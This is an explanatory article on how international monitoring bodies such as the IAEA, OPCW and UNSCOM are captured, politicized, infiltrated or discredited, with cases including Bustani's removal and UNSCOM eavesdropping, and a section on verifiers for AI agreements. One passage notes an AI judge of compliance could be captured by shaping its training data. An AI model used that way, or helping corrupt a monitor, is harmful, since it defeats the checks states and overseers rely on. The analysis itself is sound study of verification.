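# Capture and politicization of international monitoring bodies and AI verifiers

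## What monitoring bodies do and how they can be captured

A monitoring body is an organisation that checks whether states keep an agreement and reports what it finds. Governments use one when they want an agreement but do not trust each other to keep it. The body gets its staff, money and permission to enter from the same governments it judges. Any of them may try to steer it, use it to spy, or ruin its reputation, and governments criticised in a report often accuse their rivals of having done so, sometimes correctly. Designers of agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same problem, because those agreements would also need someone or something to check compliance.

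The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, uses measures called safeguards to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It has 180 member states and about 2,500 staff, according to *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* (Di Sario, 2026). Its 35-seat Board of Governors votes on non-compliance. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), 13 of the seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology. The full membership elects the other 22 to two-year terms.

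The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, verifies that its members destroy their chemical weapons and make no new ones, and it investigates alleged attacks. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, only citizens of member states may serve as its inspectors. An Executive Council of 41 elected states supervises the staff and takes up cases of non-compliance, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council* page.

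After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council set up a temporary special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors. The Security Council, where five states hold vetoes, decided how to respond to their reports.

### Why states let inspectors in

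Admitting inspectors is dangerous for a government with secrets. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) builds a theory of arms control on that danger. An inspector who walks through a military base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons also learns the layout of the base and the condition of the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off, because access that reveals cheating also reveals what an enemy would like to know before an attack.

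Their model has two states. State B could arm in secret, and state A offers B concessions in return for restraint. In each period B can pay a cost k for a chance λ of acquiring the new weapon. If the attempt succeeds, everyone sees it; if it fails, A still detects it with probability τ. B stays honest when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here S is what the two sides save by keeping the deal rather than letting it collapse, W is what B can expect once armed, V is what B can expect if A catches and punishes it, and δ discounts the future. The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, and the left-hand side is what B stands to lose. That loss grows with the chance of detection, τ, so B would cheat if τ were below some minimum, τ_min. Inspections raise τ, but they also improve A's prospects in a war. Beyond some level of access, τ_max, A would do better to attack with what it has learned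 than to keep the deal. An agreement with inspections can exist only if τ_min is no greater than τ_max.

In the model, if inspection had no military side effect, a deal would always be available, however strong the temptation, because B would lose nothing by allowing full inspection. On this account, inspections that give away too much prevent arms control, and distrust alone does not.

The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles fits the theory well. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors might learn about American stealth technology and radar. The treaty became possible once negotiators settled for narrower access. For example, a sensor at a missile factory could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing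 the design of the others. Governments may also oppose inspection to hide weakness. In 1932 the British Admiralty argued against inspection because it might disclose how far stocks of war material had run down.

Iraq is a harder case. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors to protect his regime and his life, even though he no longer had banned weapons to hide. Other scholars hold that no inspections could have proved that he had none. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, did establish the truth at modest cost. But Iraq's government had fallen by then, so the team did not face the limits of an inspector who needs the host's permission.

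A third-party monitor could protect the inspected party's secrets by seeing everything and telling the other side only whether that party complied. Coe and Vaynman accept this in principle but name two ways it can fail. A biased monitor may not report cheating it has found. A monitor that an adversary has penetrated leaks the secrets it promised to keep, as UNSCOM reportedly did to the United States.

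### The steps of a finding

A finding is a monitoring body's stated conclusion about whether something happened or whether a state kept a rule. The process starts with setting the body's mandate, making appointments and providing money. It continues through collection, analysis, the report and a vote, and ends with states using the finding. A party that wants to control the result can try to do so at any of these steps.

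The mandate determines what inspectors may look at. The IAEA's rights in each country depend on the agreements that country has signed, and negotiators sometimes exclude whole categories of site from routine monitoring. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases. Coe and Vaynman explain this omission as a trade-off, since easy access to the bases would also have given the United States targeting information.

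Under the IAEA's Statute, the Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the approval of the General Conference of all member states, and the Director General appoints the staff. The Director General and staff may not take instructions from outside the agency, and member states promise not to try to influence them. Governments still care who holds these posts. In November 2026, Ukraine objected to a plan to give a senior post to a Russian official under Ukrainian sanctions, as ABC News reported in *Ukraine criticizes IAEA plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official to senior post* (2026).

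The IAEA's plan, *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), allocates €171.4 million of the €436.1 million operating budget for 2026 to nuclear verification. The regular budget covers inspections, but according to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), better instruments and methods depend heavily on extra contributions from member states and other partners.

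Collection is the step that most people picture. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) shows that inspectors' own data are only part of the evidence. The agency also uses states' declarations about themselves, news reports, scientific papers, commercial announcements and information that governments volunteer about other governments. A rival state's intelligence service can therefore openly add material to the evidence.

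Analysts compare these streams with each other. If a state declares one quantity of plutonium and inspectors measure another, someone has to explain the difference. Cross-checking protects well against a single false or planted item, but less well when several items that look independent all come from one government.

The secretariat, the permanent staff under the director-general, writes up the result. Most findings are routine. According to a statement from the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, the IAEA drew its "broader conclusion" for 75 states in its report for 2025, meaning that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use, and was still evaluating 63 others. When inspectors find non-compliance, the Statute requires them to report it to the Director General, who must pass it to the Board. A finding may also identify who carried out an act, which is called attribution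 and tends to cause more trouble.

Next the governing body, made up of member states' representatives, votes. It decides on budgets, appointments and the consequences of a finding. The IAEA's Board can find non-compliance by a simple majority of those present and voting, and must then report it to the Security Council. The OPCW's Executive Council generally needs a two-thirds majority on matters of substance. But if a member demands a challenge inspection of another member at short notice, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council votes to stop it. Stopping it takes 31 of the 41 votes, so the inspection goes ahead if at least eleven governments decline to oppose it.

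Finally, states decide how to use the finding. The IAEA can cut off its own assistance and suspend a member's privileges, but sanctions and force are up to the Security Council and individual governments. States also decide how much doubt they will tolerate. In early 1963, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and Washington was asking for seven, and neither number came from seismologists.

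### Capture, politicization, infiltration and discrediting

Monitoring can go wrong in four ways, which people angry about a report tend to confuse. Capture is lasting control by one party over what a monitoring body looks for, concludes or reports. Politicization is letting political interests rather than evidence decide how a finding is made, timed, voted on or used. Infiltration is a state's use of a monitoring body as cover or a channel for its own intelligence work. Discrediting is an effort to make others disbelieve a monitoring body, whether or not its findings are sound.

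Suppose a treaty bans a certain nerve agent, and inspectors visit a pesticide plant in the imaginary country of Brel at the request of its neighbour, Arden. They report that the plant made the agent. A retired chemist suspects capture, because Arden has paid for the inspectors' laboratory for ten years and picked each of its heads, and the laboratory has never cleared an enemy of Arden. A diplomat does not object to the laboratory but complains of politicization, because the director-general held the report back for five months and released it two days before a vote on sanctions, as Arden's allies had asked. A general in Brel has discovered infiltration, since one of the inspectors worked for Arden's intelligence service and spent the visit mapping air defences. Brel's own security service is discrediting the inspectors with a forged email in which one of them admits to swapping the samples,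 and a newspaper reader in another country believes it.

In each of these versions, the plant may have made the agent. Only the chemist has a good reason to question the laboratory result itself. The diplomat's facts are about timing, and the general's are about what else the visit was for. The general's facts still have some bearing on the chemistry, because an intelligence service that can place a spy on the team might also be able to tamper with a sample.

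Suppose instead that the laboratory is honest and the samples are clean, but the motion fails in the governing body because enough governments that buy gas from Brel declare the evidence insufficient, some without having opened the annexes. The vote is politicized, but this doesn't affect the quality of the report.

A captured body can still report truly. If Arden controls the laboratory, the laboratory will report that Brel made the agent whether or not Brel did, so the report will be true if Brel did. But capture destroys the report's value as evidence. Suppose an honest laboratory reports the agent in 95 of every 100 cases where a plant has made it and in one of every 100 where it has not. A positive report then multiplies the odds of guilt by 95. If a captured laboratory reports the agent in 95 of every 100 cases either way, a positive report leaves the odds unchanged, and a reader who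 knows of the capture learns nothing. A subtler captor would leave the chemistry alone and control only which plants inspectors visit. Every finding would then be true, but the list of findings would still mislead because nobody had inspected Arden.

Real disputes often combine several complaints. The spying through UNSCOM was infiltration, and it also gave Iraq a way to discredit the inspectors. Iran's charges against the IAEA are similarly mixed, as is the quarrel over the OPCW's report on the 2018 attack at Douma in Syria. An effort to spread disbelief doesn't need forgeries. Daley describes how opponents of a nuclear test ban used cavity decoupling, in which setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity muffles its seismic signal. The effect was real, but opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying.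 They could therefore cast doubt on a verification system before anyone had built it.

### Two meanings of "AI verifier"

The term "AI verifier" can mean either a system that checks compliance with rules about AI or an AI system that judges evidence of compliance with any rule, including rules on plutonium or nerve agents. The first kind might monitor specialised chips, the data centres that house them, or training runs, the long computations that produce a model. It need not contain any AI; a tamper-proof seal on a rack of chips would qualify.

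As an example of rule-checking for AI, Daley describes a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Laboratories and data-centre operators would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly governed secretariat would compare these with inventories of chips. Krawec sketches an inventory modelled on the itemised list of nuclear material that the IAEA requires for each facility. It would cover chips, processors, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now, because no central body has the power to demand it.

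The IAEA already uses AI to judge evidence in a limited way. Its database gathers news, journal articles and social media posts twice a day, and software ranks each item by its predicted relevance to safeguards. Analysts then confirm or discard the items by hand. Under an initiative called SGAi, the agency plans to find and deploy more uses of AI in nuclear verification, with policies to govern them.

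To capture a system that counts chips, a state would have to compromise its hardware, software or cryptographic keys, but it might be able to capture an AI judge just by shaping the judge's training data.

An agreement on AI could easily use both, which would sharpen the trade-off between transparency and security. Daley points out that an AI analyst could combine even a series of bare compliance reports with power consumption, hiring and satellite images, and infer how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. The inspected party also has to worry about stored records, which a rival may analyse years later with better systems. Daley therefore asks for "filterability", meaning monitoring channels that separate information about compliance from everything else and let the inspected party verify what the monitor collected, kept and disclosed.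 He concedes that it is still conjecture whether such channels can work against a hostile state.

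## Who appoints, pays and votes

Member governments can legally influence a monitoring body because they choose its head, fund it, lend it specialists and vote on its reports. The danger of capture arises when one government or bloc can use these powers without anyone else's agreement.

### The veto in 1946 and 1961

The first plan for international control of nuclear energy failed partly over voting. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect the rest. He insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, wanted nuclear weapons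 banned and existing bombs destroyed before the controls were in place, and he refused to give up the veto.

Gromyko later argued that a majority in the control agency might take one-sided decisions, and that the Soviet Union could not count on that majority's goodwill. His concern was reasonable, since ten members voted for the Commission's report at the end of 1946 and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. An agency with similar membership would have had power over Soviet industry as well as the right to inspect it. But Baruch's objection to the veto was also reasonable, because a state that kept its veto could break the agreement and then block the penalty.

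Fifteen years later the dispute moved from punishment to inspection itself. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a nuclear test ban in Geneva and had agreed that a single impartial administrator would run the inspectorate. On 21 March 1961 the Soviet delegation withdrew its consent. It now wanted a council with one member each for the Soviet Union, the Western powers and the uncommitted countries, and no action unless all three agreed. In a memorandum reproduced in the State Department's *Airgram From the Department of State*, the American official John McCloy called this a nullification of independent inspection.

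Khrushchev had wanted the same arrangement, often called the troika, for the UN Secretariat since the previous autumn. According to Time's *The Three Horses*, he traced the idea to the Congo crisis, in which Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld had outmanoeuvred the Soviets. He explained the principle to the American columnist Walter Lippmann in April. According to Lippmann's account, relayed in The Press' *Hopes Fade At Geneva* (1961), Khrushchev held that "while there are neutral countries there are no neutral men".

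Khrushchev's claim that there are no neutral men is hard to dismiss as a claim about people. Every administrator has a nationality, a career and more friends in some capitals than in others, and governments try to pick heads who suit them. In 1962, The Harvard Crimson's *No Neutral Men* proposed answering Khrushchev with a list of reputable American scientists willing to carry out inspections, but he could have objected to them because they were American.

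The remedy is flawed. If no man is neutral, the third director isn't neutral either. But this hardly matters when decisions must be unanimous, because he can never carry a decision against the Soviet director and can only add another veto.

Suppose the inspectors ask to visit the sites of 20 suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union, two of which were bomb tests. A Soviet director who refused only those two visits would reveal which tremors were the tests. He could hide them better by refusing eight visits, including those two, on the grounds of military secrecy. The inspectors would then find earthquakes at the twelve sites they visited, but would not learn what caused the other eight tremors. The Western director could do the same for tests in Nevada.

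In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, the veto attacks τ, the chance of catching a state whose attempt to arm has failed. With a veto over inspections, τ falls to whatever other countries' seismographs and spies can manage alone. If that is nothing, the condition for honesty shrinks to

δλS ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

and the only things that still deter a cheat are the cost of trying and the collapse of the deal if the attempt succeeds.

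Khrushchev's premise supports a different design, in which every bloc has people inside the monitoring body who can see all the evidence and publish a dissent, but no bloc can stop an inspection. The OPCW's rule for challenge inspections comes close to meeting the second condition, since stopping one takes the votes of 31 of 41 governments. Under the troika, one of the three directors could have done it. The OPCW's rule can work without anyone being neutral, as long as no bloc controls 31 votes.

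Khrushchev also complained to Lippmann that the Western demand for about 20 inspections a year was a demand for "complete reconnaissance" of his country. The troika's veto would certainly have protected Soviet secrets, but it would also have defeated the inspectorate's purpose. At their meeting in Vienna that June, Khrushchev told President Kennedy that the troika was "not negotiable". The treaty that the three governments signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests and created no inspectorate.

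### Seats, dues and lent staff

A seat on a governing body lets a government read reports early, draft resolutions, and vote on money and on who heads the organization. Thirteen states sit on the IAEA's Board because of their advanced nuclear technology, and they have an advantage because the most advanced of them nearly always have a seat while other members rotate. Their thirteen votes are five short of a majority when all 35 governors vote, but are enough if at least ten of the others abstain. At the OPCW, 14 of the 41 Council members can block an ordinary decision of substance by voting no or abstaining. States can also lose their seats, as Russia did when it failed to win re-election to the OPCW's Council in November 2023.

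Large contributors also have a cruder kind of power, because they can threaten to withhold money. The OPCW divides its costs among members using the United Nations scale of assessments, adjusted for differences in membership. In 2002 the United States paid about 22% of the OPCW's budget of about $54 million, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. That share, about $12 million, was trivial for the US government but large for the OPCW. The American share on the UN scale for 2025 to 2027 is still 22%, but China's has risen to about 20%, so two governments could now make a serious threat to stop paying. At the IAEA, the United States pays roughly a quarter of the regular budget.

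Paying late has some of the same effect as refusing to pay. Under the charters of both organisations, a member loses its vote only when its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two years. A state with a 22% share could therefore withhold close to 44% of a year's budget and still vote. The benefit to that state is limited, though, because a cash shortage cuts inspections of its friends as well as its enemies and cannot change what a laboratory finds in a sample.

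Earmarked gifts give donors more selective influence. A donor that pays for satellite imagery or a better laboratory decides which of the secretariat's abilities will grow. Since the IAEA relies on such gifts to improve its instruments and methods, donors can shape what it will be good at detecting in ten years. Other donors can fund what the first one neglects, and the secretariat can decline gifts, but it will decline few if it is short of money.

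Governments also lend staff to monitoring bodies. The IAEA calls some of them cost-free experts because their own governments pay for them. The lending government gets an employee who knows how the agency works and who may share the technical assumptions of their home laboratory. The agency gets skills it could not afford, sometimes ones that exist only inside nuclear-weapon programmes. Lent staff come under the director-general's authority and must keep the agency's secrets. How well these rules work depends on how many of the staff come from one place, and they worked badly at UNSCOM, which borrowed most of its inspectors.

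Political scientists have tried to measure this kind of influence. Michal Parízek's *Control, Soft Information, and the Politics of International Organizations Staffing* (2017) explains the nationalities of staff by two motives. Governments want their own citizens in a secretariat for control, and secretariats want people who understand conditions in the member states. Counting staff by nationality cannot by itself distinguish between these motives.

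In *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), Ranjit Lall compared more than fifty international organisations using performance ratings published by donor governments. Organisations that were independent of governments in practice tended to perform better, but formal independence did not predict performance. Lall found that independence in practice came from alliances with groups other than national governments and from work too technical for governments to supervise closely. This is encouraging for inspectorates, whose work is highly technical. But donors may give better ratings to organisations that suit them, and most of the organisations Lall compared do not judge their own members' compliance with arms agreements.

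### The removal of José Bustani

In 2002 the United States used its money, its allies and the voting rules to remove the head of the OPCW, José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat who had led the organisation since 1997. The member states had reappointed him by acclamation in May 2000, a year early. Bustani wrote, in letters collected in the OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002), that the United States had initiated the early reappointment and that Secretary of State Colin Powell had written to him in February 2001 to praise the organisation's record. In January 2002 American diplomats asked Brazil to recall him. According to Bustani, Brazil called the request inappropriate and replied that it was fully satisfied with his performance and had no say in his future. On 28 February the Americans asked him directly to resign, and he refused.

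The United States argued that Bustani had managed the OPCW badly and overstepped his authority. In his *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties* (2002), the US representative, Donald Mahley, accused him of deficit spending, capricious treatment of staff and contempt for the Executive Council. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) describes an American paper that also accused Bustani of threatening punitive inspections of industrial sites in five states that had complained to him, and of offering OPCW inspectors for the UN's work in Iraq over members' objections. An American official told Brugger that the last straw was an attempt to remove Bustani's Australian deputy, John Gee.

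Bustani replied that internal and external auditors had found no mismanagement. He wrote that the organisation was short of money because members had set the budget too low and some, including the United States, had not paid. He said he was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, as his mandate required. He later said that Washington had seen his organisation as an obstacle in Iraq, according to the Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*.

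Neither side's account is complete. The OPCW's finances were in a bad state, since it was carrying out only 55% of its planned inspections that year, but unpaid dues would have caused that under a good manager too. GAO set out to review the OPCW's management but had to narrow its study because OPCW and State Department officials restricted its access. Ralph Earle, an American arms negotiator, told the Associated Press years later that Bustani "had a big ego" and ignored the views of member states, as the Sun Journal reported. Earle and a colleague also said that the idea of removing Bustani had not started with John Bolton, the under secretary of state who pressed him to resign. The US government's own paper confirms that Bustani's initiative on Iraq was a grievance, but not that it was the decisive one.

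The most damaging evidence against Bustani concerns his own independence. On 5 April he circulated a paper to all foreign ministers promising no special treatment for the largest contributors. On the same day, according to Mahley, he privately offered to give Gee's post to an American "freely chosen by the United States" if Washington would drop the special session. Mahley read this out as proof of hypocrisy. It also shows how a threat of dismissal can weaken a director-general's independence, since Bustani feared for his job and was offering a senior post to the government that threatened him.

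Washington lost the first vote and won the second, under different rules.

| Vote in 2002 | For | Against | Abstaining | Majority required | Votes needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Council, March: call to resign | 17 | 5 | 18 | Two-thirds of all 41 members | 28 |
| Conference of all members, 22 April: dismissal | 48 | 7 | 43 | Two-thirds of those voting for or against | 37 |

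The March motion would have passed under the Conference's rule, with 17 of the 22 votes cast, and the April motion would have failed under the Council's rule, since its 48 votes came from only a third of the 145 members. In a letter of 2 April, Bustani warned governments that an abstention in the Conference would help to remove him, and asked his supporters to vote no. Brazil, China, Russia, Iran, Mexico, Cuba and Belarus voted no.

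Some of the 48 states that voted to remove Bustani may have done so to protect the OPCW's budget. An OPCW official told Brugger that the United States had made "implicit threats" to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed, and the Southeast Missourian (2002) reported the threat as a fact. Bustani made the same allegation. It is not known how many votes the threat changed, and many of the 48 were American allies that might have voted for removal without it.

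Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision that no court could review. The judges rejected this argument in *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003. They held that a director-general is an international civil servant, that the reasons given for dismissing Bustani were "extremely vague", and that he had had no chance to defend himself before an impartial body. They reasoned that officials would be exposed to pressure and political change if the members could end an appointment at their unfettered discretion. They accepted that grave misconduct might justify removal, after due process.

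The judges set the decision aside and awarded Bustani his salary up to May 2005, less what he had already received, and €50,000 for moral injury. He had asked for €1 million, which he meant to give to the OPCW's aid programme for developing countries. The judges did not rule on the alleged funding threat, because the lack of due process was enough to decide the case.

The judgment is a weak limit on powerful members. It came fifteen months after the vote, and Bustani did not ask for his job back. His successor, Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina, had by then been in office for a year with Washington's warm approval. The OPCW paid the damages. A government that wants to remove the head of a monitoring body now knows that it can succeed, and that the organisation may have to pay damages.

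### Yukiya Amano and the American cable

States can more easily choose a sympathetic head than remove an uncooperative one. In July 2009 the IAEA's Board elected Yukiya Amano of Japan by 23 votes to 11, with one abstention. He needed two-thirds of the votes cast, so he would have fallen one vote short if the abstaining governor had voted against him.

That October, before Amano took office, American diplomats in Vienna described their talks with him in a cable that WikiLeaks published in 2010. They wrote that he was "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and the handling of Iran's alleged weapons programme. They also wrote that he had warned them he would have to make concessions to the developing countries, which expected him to be fair-minded and independent.

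The cable shows that American diplomats saw Amano as an ally, and that he had discussed with them matters on which he was supposed to take no instructions. But it is their summary of what he said. As incoming director-general, he had reason to reassure the agency's largest contributor, and the diplomats had reason to report success to Washington. Amano may also have held these views already, in which case Washington had no need to control him because it had backed someone who agreed with it.

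The cable was written before he had made any findings as director-general, so it does not show that he changed one. Establishing capture would require comparing the agency's later reports with the evidence behind them. Still, an Iranian official who read the cable had a fair reason to check those reports more closely.

### Rafael Grossi's candidacy

Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, has a different problem because he wants a job that the inspected states and their rivals can deny him. Argentina nominated him for UN Secretary-General in November 2025. A candidate needs the votes of at least nine of the Security Council's 15 members and no veto from the five permanent members. Those five include the United States, which has attacked Iranian nuclear sites, and Russia, whose forces hold Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, where the IAEA monitors safety.

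The General Assembly had asked candidates with posts in the UN system to "consider suspending their work" to avoid conflicts of interest. Rebeca Grynspan, the head of the UN's trade and development agency, stepped aside when she entered the race, but Grossi kept his post. According to PassBlue's *Grossi Holds On to His IAEA Job While Running for UN Boss* (2026), he said that the resolution obliged him only to consider the matter, that he had done so, and that the nature of his responsibilities meant he must continue. He did not reply when PassBlue asked how he would keep campaign funding separate from his official work. His financial disclosure is a single sentence promising to pay for the campaign himself.

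Critics of Grossi's candidacy for UN secretary-general say it is unfair to the other candidates, since a serving director-general travels and meets foreign ministers at the agency's expense. They also worry that it could affect the IAEA's findings. A former UN official told PassBlue that Grossi might want to come down hard on Russia after an incident at Zaporizhzhia and then remember that Russia can veto his appointment. Ezequiel Jiménez Martínez, a researcher in international law, expected him to avoid angering the United States. *Iran Opposes Grossi's UN Secretary-General Candidacy* (Vilches Arguello, 2025) reported that Iran has objected to his candidacy because he did not condemn the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025.

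Sam Daws, a former UN official, defended Grossi's record, calling him "quite a neutral, steady, international civil servant". Daws also noted that the IAEA is only loosely attached to the UN, but later said the request to consider stepping aside probably did apply to Grossi.

Most of this criticism is about what Grossi might do. The closest to a specific charge comes from Jean Krasno, who campaigns for a woman Secretary-General and has complained about the timing of his statements on Iran before the June 2025 attacks. Ukraine's objection in November 2026 to a senior IAEA post for a sanctioned Russian official will strengthen suspicions of a bargain with Moscow. The appointment is poor evidence of one, though, because a Russian took charge of the agency's nuclear energy department in 2015, long before Grossi was a candidate for Secretary-General. Grossi has a conflict of interest whether or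 not it has influenced him, and appointing an acting head who wasn't seeking votes would have removed it.

If he has been courting the permanent members, it has not worked. In the poll of 30 October 2026 he came second, with nine votes in favour and four against, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 7th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). In the tenth poll, on 30 November, he had seven votes in favour and eight against, including three from permanent members, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). The ballots are secret, so nobody outside the Council can be certain which three. No candidate had won by 4 December, and the current Secretary-General's term ends on 31 December.

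## Inspectors accused of spying in Iraq

UNSCOM, the commission that searched Iraq for banned weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, got its intelligence and most of its inspectors from governments. Iraq had been calling the inspectors spies for years when, in January 1999, American officials admitted that they had listened to Saddam Hussein's security forces through equipment that UN inspectors had installed, and that they had kept some of what they heard. In March the Washington Post reported a separate eavesdropping operation, which American agents had hidden from UNSCOM.

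### Why UNSCOM needed intelligence agencies

In Resolution 687 of April 1991, the Security Council decided that economic sanctions on Iraq would stay in place until it gave up its banned weapons. That May, Iraq accepted very broad inspection rights. Inspectors could arrive without notice at any site, declared or not, and Iraq could not refuse them. They could copy documents, interview staff, install monitoring equipment, take samples and fly reconnaissance aircraft.

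The Council expected Iraq to declare its weapons so that inspectors could count and destroy them, but Iraq hid many of them. In one early inspection, a team under the American David Kay climbed a water tower at a military base and saw trucks leaving by the back gate. According to Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999), the inspectors chased the trucks, Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads, and the inspectors photographed calutrons, giant magnets that can enrich uranium. In September Kay's team found plans for a bomb in a Baghdad office building. The Iraqis would not let them leave with their film, so they spent four days in the building's car park.

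Raids like these work only if inspectors know where to go. Kay said he doubted he would have found anything without satellite photographs and similar help. By June 1992 the teams were running out of leads, according to The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992).

The United States lent UNSCOM a U-2 spy plane, but the UN had nobody trained to read its photographs. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who ran UNSCOM until 1997, recruited people who could, including Scott Ritter, a former intelligence officer in the US Marines. Ritter arrived in September 1991 to help set up what Ekéus called an Information Assessment Unit. In the Frontline interview *What UNSCOM Achieved*, Ritter said that UNSCOM had to take photo analysts from intelligence agencies because that is where they work. The CIA also supplied planners from its covert-action branch. Ritter said that Ekéus knew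 who employed them and that the two men did not talk about it.

Other governments did the same. Russia sent a senior KGB officer, according to TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999). Ekéus made inspectors sign contracts promising never to tell their governments what they found, according to Lynch's *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (1999). Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who succeeded Ekéus, told Scoblic in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* (1999) that members of his staff had still leaked reports and assessments to the governments that sent them. He added that he was not talking about Americans.

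UNSCOM moved from reading photographs towards intercepting messages because Iraq was hiding evidence. In July 1992 Iraqi officials kept inspectors out of the Agriculture Ministry, where UNSCOM believed they were storing an archive of weapons documents. Crowds pelted the inspectors' cars for days, a man tried to stab an inspector through a window, and the Security Council did nothing. When a team got in weeks later, it found empty rooms. In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan and explained that the Special Security Organization, which protected Saddam, was also hiding documents and equipment from the inspectors.

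### Radio intercepts that UNSCOM approved

In 1995 Ritter went to Israel and asked its intelligence service for portable radio scanners and recorders. Ekéus approved the first "special collection missions" the next year. The fullest account is a Washington Post article of 8 January 1999, which Klevnas reposted in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq, worked out which frequencies the security forces used and recorded their coded messages. They sent the recordings by hand to Britain, Israel and the United States, where analysts decoded them. Some messages warned weapons facilities that inspectors were coming and told them what to hide. The inspectors never learned of these warnings in time to act on them, but they did learn how Iraq hid things.

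The recordings also contained much about Saddam's security, because his guards used the same encrypted frequencies to protect him as to hide material. Ekéus said that early in 1997 he told members of the Security Council that tracking weapons might also produce information that helped track Saddam. Ritter told Lynch that his team would "dump" anything about Saddam's personal safety. But foreign analysts had the same recordings, and UNSCOM could not make them discard that information.

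In March 1998 the United States took over the operation. American agents entered Baghdad as members of an UNSCOM team and installed automatic receivers, which they hid in ordinary-looking objects. The receivers relayed messages by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping service. American officials said the change protected inspectors, whose lives would have been in danger if Iraqis had caught them with scanners. British analysts were also tired of listening to thousands of hours of talk, 99% of it useless, according to TIME. Ritter thought the real motive was control, and said the United States had pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw so that it alone would have the intelligence.

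UNSCOM now depended on Washington for its own intercepts. The Israelis had returned complete transcripts, but the NSA returned partial ones, and only to Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer. American officials withheld them from Ritter, who had thought of the programme, because he had married a Russian and because the Justice Department was investigating whether he had given secrets to Israel.

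In July 1998 UNSCOM sent an Australian specialist to Baghdad to help run the equipment. Ritter told Vest and Madsen (1999), in an interview for *A Most Unusual Collection Agency*, that the specialist soon complained of collecting a huge volume of data and hearing nothing back about its value. The specialist believed he was working on a massive intelligence operation that did not fit UNSCOM's purpose.

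The American government maintained that it passed on everything relevant to UNSCOM's work, but UNSCOM could not check this. At one point UNSCOM officials were so suspicious that the Americans let them visit NSA headquarters to inspect the raw material. The officials could compare what they saw with the transcripts they had received, but they still had to trust the NSA to show them everything.

The story broke on 6 January 1999, and several of the first responses were misleading. Gellman's *UNSCOM colluded with US* reported that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had obtained what he considered convincing evidence that inspectors had helped American efforts to undermine the Iraqi regime. Annan's spokesman replied that he had "no evidence of any kind" that UNSCOM had assisted American intelligence (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). Butler said that UNSCOM had never spied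 for anybody. The State Department denied working with UNSCOM to collect information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". This denial did not rule out that the United States had collected such information while looking for weapons, and American officials confirmed the next day that it had.

Annan's office probably knew more than his spokesman suggested. William Arkin, an American defence analyst, later wrote that the office had hired him in 1998 to investigate these allegations, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on emptywheel (2005), *They've Been Lying since 1991*. Annan's circle also had a motive for leaking. Lippman and Goshko's sources said it wanted to be rid of Butler, whom Russia and China disliked. The American government confirmed the main facts, however, so the leakers' motives matter little to whether the story was true.

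The Americans had a serious defence. The Security Council had asked all states to give UNSCOM every assistance, including information, so UNSCOM could lawfully accept help from intelligence agencies. Iraq had also given Saddam Hussein's bodyguards the job of hiding things from inspectors, so anyone listening for concealment would also hear about his security. A senior American intelligence officer suggested to TIME that they could not be expected to ignore anything interesting they picked up.

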